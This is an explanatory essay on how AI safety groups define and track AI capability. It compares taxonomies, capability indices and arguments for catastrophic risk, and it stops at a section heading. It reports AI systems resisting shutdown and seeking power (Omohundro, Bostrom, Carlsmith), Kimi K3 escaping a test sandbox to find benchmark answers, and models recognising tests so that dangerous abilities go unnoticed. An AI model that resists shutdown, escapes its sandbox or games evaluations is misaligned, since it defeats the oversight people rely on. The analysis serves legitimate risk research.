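# How the AI safety and existential-risk community frames AI as one capability trajectory

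## What the extinction statement and the International AI Safety Reports mean by "AI"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do tasks that normally take human intelligence. The term also refers to everything the field has produced, from chess programs and credit scores to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Groups that worry about AI differ in which of these things they worry about.

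The AI safety and existential-risk community consists of the researchers, institutes and writers who work mainly on catastrophic or extinction-level risk from advanced AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Members of this community disagree, sometimes sharply, about how likely such an outcome is. Most of them nonetheless focus on capability, meaning what a system can do, regardless of what its makers built or sold it for. They follow the most capable general systems from year to year and tend to treat changes in those systems' abilities as one trend, called a capability trajectory. They focus less on the particular ways companies use AI, such as sifting job applications.

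Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of talking about AI as one thing. They think the single word misleads the public and lawmakers because it covers technologies that work and fail in different ways. Their disagreement with the AI safety community is partly about facts and partly a result of the two sides dividing the field into different categories.

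### Two ways of dividing AI

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares talk about AI to a world whose only word for bikes, cars, trucks and spacecraft is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers call the car dealer to ask when faster models will arrive. Kapoor told Princeton Engineering that the technologies called AI "often have nothing to do with each other."

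Narayanan and Kapoor mainly distinguish predictive from generative AI. Predictive AI forecasts how a person will behave or fare, to inform a decision about them. For example, it may score job applicants on how well they would do the job. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces content such as text, images or code. They call generative AI's progress real and remarkable but consider its products immature and open to misuse. They argue that predictive AI often does not work at all. In one of their cases, software estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care in seventeen days. After seventeen days, her insurer stopped paying, although she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help.

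The division is meant to keep readers from judging one type of AI by progress in the other. Narayanan told VentureBeat, while the book was still in draft, that rapid progress in one type "might not imply anything for the other." For example, an impressive chatbot may not show whether an insurance company's software works.

These two categories do not cover everything. *Starting reading the AI snake oil*, a chapter-by-chapter summary in the authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, lists the moderation of social media posts as another type with its own chapter.

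The International AI Safety Reports, a series that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, classify AI by how many different tasks it can do. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines general-purpose AI as models that can do many kinds of task, or that developers can adapt to do them, and any systems built on those models. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, can summarise a contract and fix a line of computer code. Narrow AI handles one specific task or a few very similar ones, as a chess program does. The type of output, such as a forecast or a poem, does not affect the classification.

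### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls on the world to treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signatories from outside research included Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a US congressman. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

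The sentence contains no definition of AI, no mention of applications such as chatbots, weapons, hiring or medicine, and no account of how extinction would come about. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) put the preamble above it at more than twice the length of the statement. The preamble gives the purpose. The organisers believed that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and they wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously. A brief statement suited that aim, because each clause of definition would probably have given some potential signatory a reason not to sign.

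The preamble's only hint about scope is the adjective "advanced". The press release is slightly more specific, referring to "advanced, future AI systems". In it, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, distinguishes immediate risks, such as malicious use and misinformation, from the threat that future AIs could pose to human existence. *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, a forum post announcing the statement, also suggests a focus on advanced future systems, since it calls the companies "AGI labs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

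So the organisers clearly did not have loan-scoring software in mind, but someone who saw only the sentence in a headline could not have known this. A reader who knew AI mainly as the computer that turned down their mortgage application could fairly conclude that scientists had just compared mortgage software to nuclear war. This is a clear case of the "vehicle" confusion, and the complaint seems right about the sentence. It has much less force against the longer documents that governments and scientists wrote later.

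### From Bletchley to "emerging risks"

In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covers two sets of concerns. The first arises from AI already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice. The governments list fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight among the issues to address there, and describe them all as critically important. The second set consists of "particular safety risks" at what they call the frontier.

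The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition also includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", so a system that can do only one thing could count if that thing were dangerous enough. The declaration gives no example, but it names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and a model that only designs toxins would seem to qualify.

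The summit also led to the scientific reports, which left out the clause about narrow AI. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. It covered only general-purpose AI, which the contributors explained partly by their limited time to write. Its definition of a general-purpose system was broad, including any system built on a general-purpose model or on a specialised model derived from one.

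The first full report followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. Bengio and the writing team call an AI model general-purpose if it can do "a wide variety of tasks" or if developers can adapt it to do so. A model still counts if someone later tunes it for a smaller set of tasks, and a system counts if it is based on a general-purpose model. The report concentrates on general-purpose AI at least as capable as the best of the day. The definition does not require AGI. The authors warn readers not to confuse the two terms, and several models of 2024 already met the definition.

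Bengio and his coauthors no longer cited a shortage of time as a reason for leaving out narrow AI, but they kept two other reasons. Progress had been fastest in general-purpose AI, and researchers had studied and understood its risks less than those of narrow AI. Both reasons concern where a scientific review can add most, and neither implies that narrow AI is safe. They wrote that narrow AI can pose significant risks, such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. They also noted its military uses, including autonomous weapons, but left such topics to other forums.

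In practice, the 2025 report also drew on evidence about narrow AI. Its chapter on bias uses research on facial recognition, predictions of reoffending, and healthcare tools that underestimate the needs of patients from marginalised racial and ethnic backgrounds, all of which the authors class as narrow AI. They had said they would use such evidence where it helped, and much of the older evidence on bias comes from these systems.

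Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second report in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It still covers only general-purpose AI, but it also narrows the range of risks, focusing on "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of general-purpose capability. According to a footnote, the report no longer covers bias, environmental impact, privacy or copyright, all of which had chapters in 2025. It also drops the separate chapters on market concentration and the global divide in AI research.

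Bengio and colleagues justify the change with what they call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act before the evidence is in may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. They argue that the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, so a careful review is most useful there. They also wanted to complement work on AI's broader effects, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is defensible, but a rule favouring poorly understood risks will tend to push out well-documented harms. Someone who reads only the 2026 report could conclude that discrimination by AI had become a minor matter, when Bengio and colleagues had left the subject to others.

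The reports also use "emerging" loosely, since some of the risks they cover are already here. Criminals, for example, already use AI for fraud and blackmail. The remaining chapters cover scams and other AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs, and human autonomy, including companion apps and loneliness. Few of these are extinction risks, so the series has a wider scope than the 2023 statement. Extinction is discussed under loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 report says that some experts took outcomes that severe seriously, while others found loss of control implausible.

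The glossaries of the two full reports define general-purpose, narrow and generative AI, but not predictive AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, who popularised the term, were both involved in the series. Kapoor belonged to the writing group for both reports, and Narayanan has been a senior adviser since the interim version. Each report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. Because the series is organised by breadth, it may not have needed the term.

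In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defined frontier AI as the most capable models in "general-purpose or specialized domains", plus the agents, groups of agents and robots that developers build on such models. This definition includes specialised systems, which the Bletchley governments had included and Bengio's teams had left out. How much this changes in practice is less clear, because the report describes the typical core of frontier AI as a large model with strong abilities across a broad range of tasks. Like the 2025 report, it leaves out military applications.

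Zeng Yi, who led that work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had signed the 2023 statement and sat on the expert panel for Bengio's first two reports. In the new report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make catastrophic and existential risk one of five areas and place the most pressing present concerns in three of the others: crime and misuse, information integrity, and critical systems. Signing the extinction statement evidently does not commit a person to one definition of AI or one ranking of its dangers.

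### Three hard cases

All three of Bengio's reports list AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, although most people would call it specialised. It predicts the three-dimensional structures of biological molecules and cannot hold a conversation or write code. The 2026 report explains that scientists can adapt models of this sort to various other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind, or designing certain peptides. The 2025 report allows a general-purpose model to stay within one domain, so long as its tasks there are "sufficiently distinct".

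Much depends on that phrase, and the report gives no rule for applying it. The 2026 report adds to the problem by describing general-purpose AI as able to do a variety of tasks "rather than being specialised for one specific function or domain". On a plain reading, this would exclude AlphaFold 3, since structural biology is one domain, yet the report's own list includes it. Breadth comes in degrees, and the line between general-purpose and narrow AI depends partly on how finely one counts tasks.

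The division by use doesn't fit AlphaFold 3 any better. It predicts molecular structures, and its predictions aren't used to make decisions about people, such as whether to grant bail, so it is not predictive AI in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. One could stretch "generative" to include it because its output is a new structure, but the usual examples of generated content are text, images and audio, so it most naturally fits neither category.

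Now take an employer who gives a chatbot model a job description and a stack of CVs, asks for a score out of ten for each applicant, and interviews the top five. The model is general-purpose by the 2025 test. It would remain so if the employer had first tuned it on old hiring records, because adaptation to a narrower set of tasks does not change a model's status. Yet the employer is using it to forecast how people will perform and to decide their prospects on that basis, which is exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by predictive AI. (If the employer asked only which applicants hold a driving licence, there would be no forecast and the label would fit less well.)

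A chatbot that ranks job applicants exposes an ambiguity in the predictive category. In a 2026 review for Jotwell, *The New "Normal"*, the legal scholar Paul Ohm takes the critical half of *AI Snake Oil* to be about "pre-generative, non-foundation-model AI", which would exclude the chatbot. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book, mostly favour defining predictive AI by its use, however it works. Their chapter summary describes it as AI that makes predictions about people which then feed into consequential decisions. They also say that loan software and ChatGPT differ in how they work as well as in what people use them for. When they wrote, those two differences usually went together, but the chatbot is both generative and predictive, because its score is generated text that the employer treats as a forecast.

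The 2025 International AI Safety Report cited studies in which AI models used for CV screening and news writing often favoured White female names over Black female names, although in some tests Hispanic or Black men fared worst. The 2026 report still covers this kind of AI, but its list of risks no longer includes bias.

The last case is a recidivism score, a number meant to express how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Suppose a court's software computes it by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that predates modern AI. The software takes a few facts about the defendant, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability:

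$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3)}}$$

Here $x_1$ might be the defendant's age, $x_2$ the number of past offences and $x_3$ the number of relatives with criminal records. The finished model consists of four numbers, the weights $b_0$ to $b_3$, which an analyst chooses so that the formula fits the records of past defendants as closely as possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor use these same three facts to show what such a score must leave out. They imagine three defendants who match on all three facts and so get the same score, though one is deeply remorseful, one was arrested by mistake, and one intends to finish the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite evidence that risk tools of this general kind do only slightly better than random guessing.

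The score is predictive in use and narrow in scope. Logistic regression is a general method that banks and hospitals also use, but the court's fitted model is specific to its task. A bank that wanted to forecast loan defaults would have to fit new weights to new data, and the court's four numbers would not help. A chatbot model can serve the court, the bank and the hospital with the same weights, and this reuse is the criterion in the 2025 test.

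Set side by side, the two divisions produce six boxes, none of them empty.

| | General-purpose | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | ChatGPT drafting a letter | A model that can only draw faces |
| Predictive | A chatbot model ranking job applicants | A recidivism score from a regression |
| Neither | AlphaFold 3 | A chess program |

The safety reports' distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI does not match the distinction in *AI Snake Oil* between predictive and generative AI. A chatbot that ranks job applicants, for example, is a general-purpose system used for prediction, and employers can run it on any new model they like. Someone who follows general capability would expect the ranking to change, perhaps for the better, with each stronger model. Kapoor, however, told VentureBeat that predictive AI fails whatever the model and however much data its makers have.

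## The argument for watching general capability

Whether a stronger chatbot also makes a better judge of job applicants is a side issue for most people who worry about extinction. Their reasons for following general capability lie scattered over philosophy papers, company documents and the international reports, and no single text has become the standard version. Put together, the reasons form an argument with four premises:

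1. In general-purpose models, many abilities improve together.
2. Dangerous abilities are among them, and developers cannot easily take those out and leave the rest.
3. The worst outcomes depend on what a system can do and how independently it acts, whatever its maker sold it for.
4. Evidence of harm arrives after the ability to cause it, so ability gives the earlier warning.

If all four premises hold, tracking the most capable general-purpose systems gives better warning of an AI catastrophe than cataloguing products does. Some of the premises are much stronger than others.

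### Abilities that improve together

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more training. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes using reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work at once. In this method, a model attempts tasks and shifts towards whatever scores well. The company reported "consistent gains in every domain". Moonshot trained for all of these domains, so the gains don't prove that getting better at one job makes a model better at others. That distinction hardly matters to someone watching for danger, because one model gains all the abilities either way.

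Kimi K3 doesn't fit this view well, because anyone who guessed its hacking ability from its general reputation would have badly overrated it. The Decoder reported that K3 came close to leading Western models on popular tests but lagged far behind them in hacking and mathematics. One hacking test used flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to TechInformed, K3 didn't manage to run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

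A defender of the premise can answer that the weakness was short-lived. K3.1 Pro appeared about three months after K3 and was far better at hacking, although Moonshot had tried to limit that ability.

### Taking the hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking uses many of the skills of ordinary programming, such as finding bugs. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to separate the two by removing cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning exercises while keeping general coding skills. The company had particular reason to be careful because it planned to publish the model's weights, which it could not recall once others had downloaded them.

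Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Cutting the hacking material from training lowered the score by 9.5 points. But the model trained without it still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point gain with the material included. Most of the improvement evidently came from something else, presumably the model getting better at code and at long tasks in general.

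This probably overstates how hard the ability is to remove. K3.1 Pro started out as K3, which could already exploit a third of the flaws, so Moonshot's cuts may have come too late to affect much of what the model knew. The scores were also close to the top of the scale, and the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model could not do, from 9.5% to 19%. As Moonshot intended, they also kept the model from pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. Without the cuts, it would have beaten DeepSeek's model.

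Filtering training data from the start has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material useful for biological weapons from a body of text, then trained fairly small language models from scratch on the rest. The models still lacked this knowledge after substantial further training on such material, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. The results probably differ from Kimi's because much of the biological danger lies in specific facts, which a filter can remove, whereas hacking mostly applies skills that the developer wants to keep. If so, developers can separate some dangerous abilities from general capability much more easily than others.

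Specialised biology and chemistry models pose a different problem for the premise, because they can be dangerous without being general. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with their company's software for designing candidate drugs. The software normally penalised molecules that it predicted to be toxic, and they changed it to favour them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. No test of general ability would have singled out this software.

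Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* (2023) argues that chatbots mostly increase the number of people who could cause harm, by explaining things to novices, while specialised design tools mostly increase the harm an expert could do.

The usual reply is that designing a molecule is not enough to make a weapon. Someone still has to obtain ingredients, make the substance and work out why the first attempt failed, and a general-purpose model could help with all of that or operate the specialised tool itself. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But a skilled team would need much less help from a general-purpose model. The premise therefore holds up well for hacking but only partly for biology,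 where it would be sensible to keep a separate list of dangerous narrow models, as the governments at Bletchley allowed for.

### Why the purpose of a system might not matter

So far the danger has come from people misusing AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues group misuse with mass unemployment, AI-driven wars and police-state surveillance. They describe these as dangers of AI as an increasingly capable tool, and think humanity could probably survive them. They think the greater danger comes from systems that stop being passive tools and become able to disempower humanity permanently.

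The classic reason for expecting trouble from such systems is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot built only to play chess. If it is advanced enough and its designers take no special precautions, he argued, it will resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources. Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources.

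A small calculation shows the logic. Suppose an agent can allow itself to be shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves it a choice of $n$ others. Suppose also that its goal assigns values to these $n + 1$ outcomes at random. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best one, so the chance that the agent does best by staying on is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With nine outcomes open to it, that is 90%. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). However, developers do not pick goals at random, and a trained model may not pursue any fixed goal very consistently. The calculation explains why the pattern would be common among possible agents, but not how often real training produces it.

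Omohundro's robot has the narrowest of purposes, but to resist shutdown it would need to know what an off switch is and how people behave. An ordinary chess program only represents the board. Joseph Carlsmith spelled out what a system would need in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), using three criteria:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
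- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

None of the three criteria depends on what the system is for. A shopping assistant could in principle meet all of them if its maker built it on a capable enough model and let it act on its own, while a recidivism score meets none.

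Carlsmith then estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

In order, these are the chances that such systems become feasible; that there are strong incentives to build and deploy them; that making safe ones is much harder than making ones that merely look attractive; that some deployed systems seek power in very damaging ways; that this grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power; and that this loss is an existential catastrophe. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. So even on Carlsmith's account, the risk depends on more than capability, since somebody also has to want these systems and deploy them.

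A model has already shown behavior faintly like an instrumental step in testing. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look for a benchmark's answers online. This is far from seizing power, but it suggests that a model can treat a barrier as one more obstacle to a good score.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh objects that the whole picture is too dramatic. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a very capable AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which many lesser harms add up. Manipulation, security failures, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights feed on one another for years and make society fragile. Eventually a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse it cannot recover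 from. If Kasirzadeh is right, Scher and colleagues are wrong to set the survivable dangers apart, because together those dangers may not be survivable.

Parts of the community have moved some way towards this. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without an AI takeover, as institutions come to depend less on human work and consent. Their mechanism still requires general capability, because AI would have to be able to replace people at most of what they do. Kasirzadeh's mechanism does not always require it. For example, facial recognition is narrow AI and is already good enough for oppressive surveillance. So the premise is persuasive about AI takeover but considerably less so about existential risk as a whole. Someone worried about accumulative risk would have to watch how governments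 and companies use ordinary AI.

### Warning time

The last premise is that by the time anyone can measure the harm from a new ability, developers have already built it and perhaps published it. This is one half of the evidence dilemma. Bengio's 2025 report faced this problem before it came out. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, before the report was published the next month. In a late note, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach until recently. Nobody outside the company knew what the model could do in practice. A policymaker who insisted on evidence of harm would have had none, but the test scores gave at least a hint of the model's abilities.

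Hints of danger can also mislead. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. If that was a false alarm, it delayed the release by only a few months, whereas a law based on a false alarm could last for decades. Scher and colleagues, who want an international halt, acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would bear heavy costs, and verification could expose secrets and open some paths to authoritarian abuse.

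Capability is also getting harder to measure because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Watching capability can give early warning of danger, but it can also produce false alarms and miss real dangers.

One common answer is the "if-then" commitment, in which a company states in advance that it will add particular protections or hold a model back if the model develops a certain dangerous ability. The company bears most of the burden only if the ability appears, which eases the dilemma somewhat. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks, most of them voluntary. Such commitments still need a working test for the ability and enough time to act between the warning and the danger.

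That time could shrink if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Each generation of models helps build the next, which is then better at helping build the one after it. Even people who care about general capability watch this one application, AI research, very closely.

In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind gave two rather different accounts of whether AI was speeding up its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. In November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing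 capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had launched four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

The two accounts are partly compatible. AI could help engineers finish more models without making the best model improve any faster. The share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own. But Kavukcuoglu credited the approach with better models as well as quicker launches, which is hard to reconcile with "no significant speed-up".

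Evidence from another company, Anthropic, points more clearly to acceleration. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the company in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the difference. If a year would have passed at the old pace between the first worrying test result and the danger itself, doubling the pace would shorten that to six months, and METR's range gives anything from about nine months down to four. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D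 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Early signs are more valuable when there is less warning time, but governments are also more likely to have to act on signs they don't yet know how to interpret.

### Dividing AI by autonomy and generality

The community can hold this view without treating all AI alike. Some of its best-known members make firm distinctions between AI systems based on how they work and how much they can do, but seldom based on which industry uses them.

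Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could become superhumanly capable and speed up its own progress without any one system pursuing long-term aims. Many writers had assumed that very advanced AI would be a single agent with goals of its own. Drexler expected the breadth to come from the collection, but developers have since tended to put it into single models, as Moonshot did with its hundreds of kinds of work, and to sell them as agents. People can still give such a model one bounded job at a time, so his proposal holds up better as advice than as a forecast.

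Yoshua Bengio would keep AI's general understanding and remove its agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his coauthors proposed a "Scientist AI" in which one part would form theories to explain what it observed and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than orders. It could speed up research or guard against harm from ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was too high. The separation between understanding and agency is fragile, because anyone could repeatedly ask the system which step would best achieve some aim and have a program carry out the answers. Even so, Bengio's proposal uses agency to divide systems that his own reports group together as general-purpose AI.

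The call to prohibit superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, divides AI by level of ability. Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. They do not ask for a ban on other AI, and the text above the demand says innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

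Such a line is hard to enforce because nobody can inspect a half-trained model and tell how intelligent it will be. Scher and colleagues would therefore limit the computing used in training. Their draft prohibits new training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, while keeping current, safe applications available. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, four times the limit. Better algorithms keep letting developers do more with the same amount of computing, so the draft lets the parties change the thresholds later.

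## Whether abilities rise together

A cap on training compute limits all of a model's abilities at once, which makes most sense if those abilities have a common source. The first premise of the argument for watching general capability was also that abilities improve together. Researchers can now examine this premise because developers and outside groups have tested hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If a model's results on some benchmarks predict its results on the rest, one number can summarize much of what the separate results show.

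### How a capability score works

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the best-known number of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who gave every model an ability $C$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

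This is the same S-shaped curve as in the recidivism formula. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how fast scores climb around that point. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which both benchmarks have a slope of 2 and a model's ability rises from 1 to 2:

| Invented example | Easier benchmark ($D=0$) | Harder benchmark ($D=1$) |
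|---|---|---|
| Before ($C=1$) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| After ($C=2$) | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The same improvement adds 10 points on the easier benchmark and 38 on the harder one, so someone who followed only the easier one would think progress had almost stopped.

Researchers know only the scores, so they use a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores.

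Now suppose the improved model still gets 0.98 on the easier benchmark but only 0.60 on the harder one, where the formula gives 0.88. No value of $C$ fits both results. Such gaps between predicted and actual scores appear when abilities are jagged, meaning that a system does well on some hard tasks and fails on easier ones. Kimi K3 would have left a large gap, because its hacking lagged far behind its results on popular tests.

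### How much one number explains

Two papers from 2024 used principal component analysis to study this question. The method finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, and calculates its share of the total variation.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* at the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. They needed a measure of general ability to test whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly measured general ability instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to forecast what larger models would do. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied the method to the data behind Epoch's index.

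| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation on first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 70.8% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those from 2023 onwards | about half |

(A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot.)

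A share of 71% is easier to judge with a little algebra. If every pair among $k$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the first component accounts for

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

of the variation. For twelve unrelated benchmarks that is one twelfth, or 8%. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between their benchmarks for chat models, which gives 70%, almost exactly what they found. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that are meant to measure much the same thing.

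Ruan and colleagues found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation. The second emphasised maths and coding, and the third mainly programming. Within a family of models built by the same recipe, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which supports the idea behind a compute cap. But families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, so a single cap would let some developers build more capable models than others.

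The 2024 figures probably overstate the strength of the common factor. The chat models in Ren and colleagues' study ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 70 billion. A range that wide can make even unrelated abilities correlate, just as vocabulary correlates with running speed in a group of toddlers and adults. Epoch AI similarly warns that sparse data over a long period produce high correlations, because models separated by years differ on almost any task.

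Epoch's lower figure comes from newer, more varied benchmarks and uses estimates for many missing scores, so the drop from 80% to half doesn't show that abilities have become less correlated. Other Epoch AI results still point to a strong common factor. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories, so models' ranking in one field evidently helps considerably in predicting their ranking in another.

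Burnham found one more component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are relatively good at acting on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. A colleague recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's model. Burnham uses the component to distinguish two explanations of the common factor. In a "deep" world, a developer who raises one underlying ability improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Burnham takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding had not produced exceptional maths ability.

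The difference matters for forecasting. If the trend is contingent, abilities could stop rising together should money run short or developers lose interest in some skills, and an ability that nobody trained for might not appear at all.

### METR's time horizons

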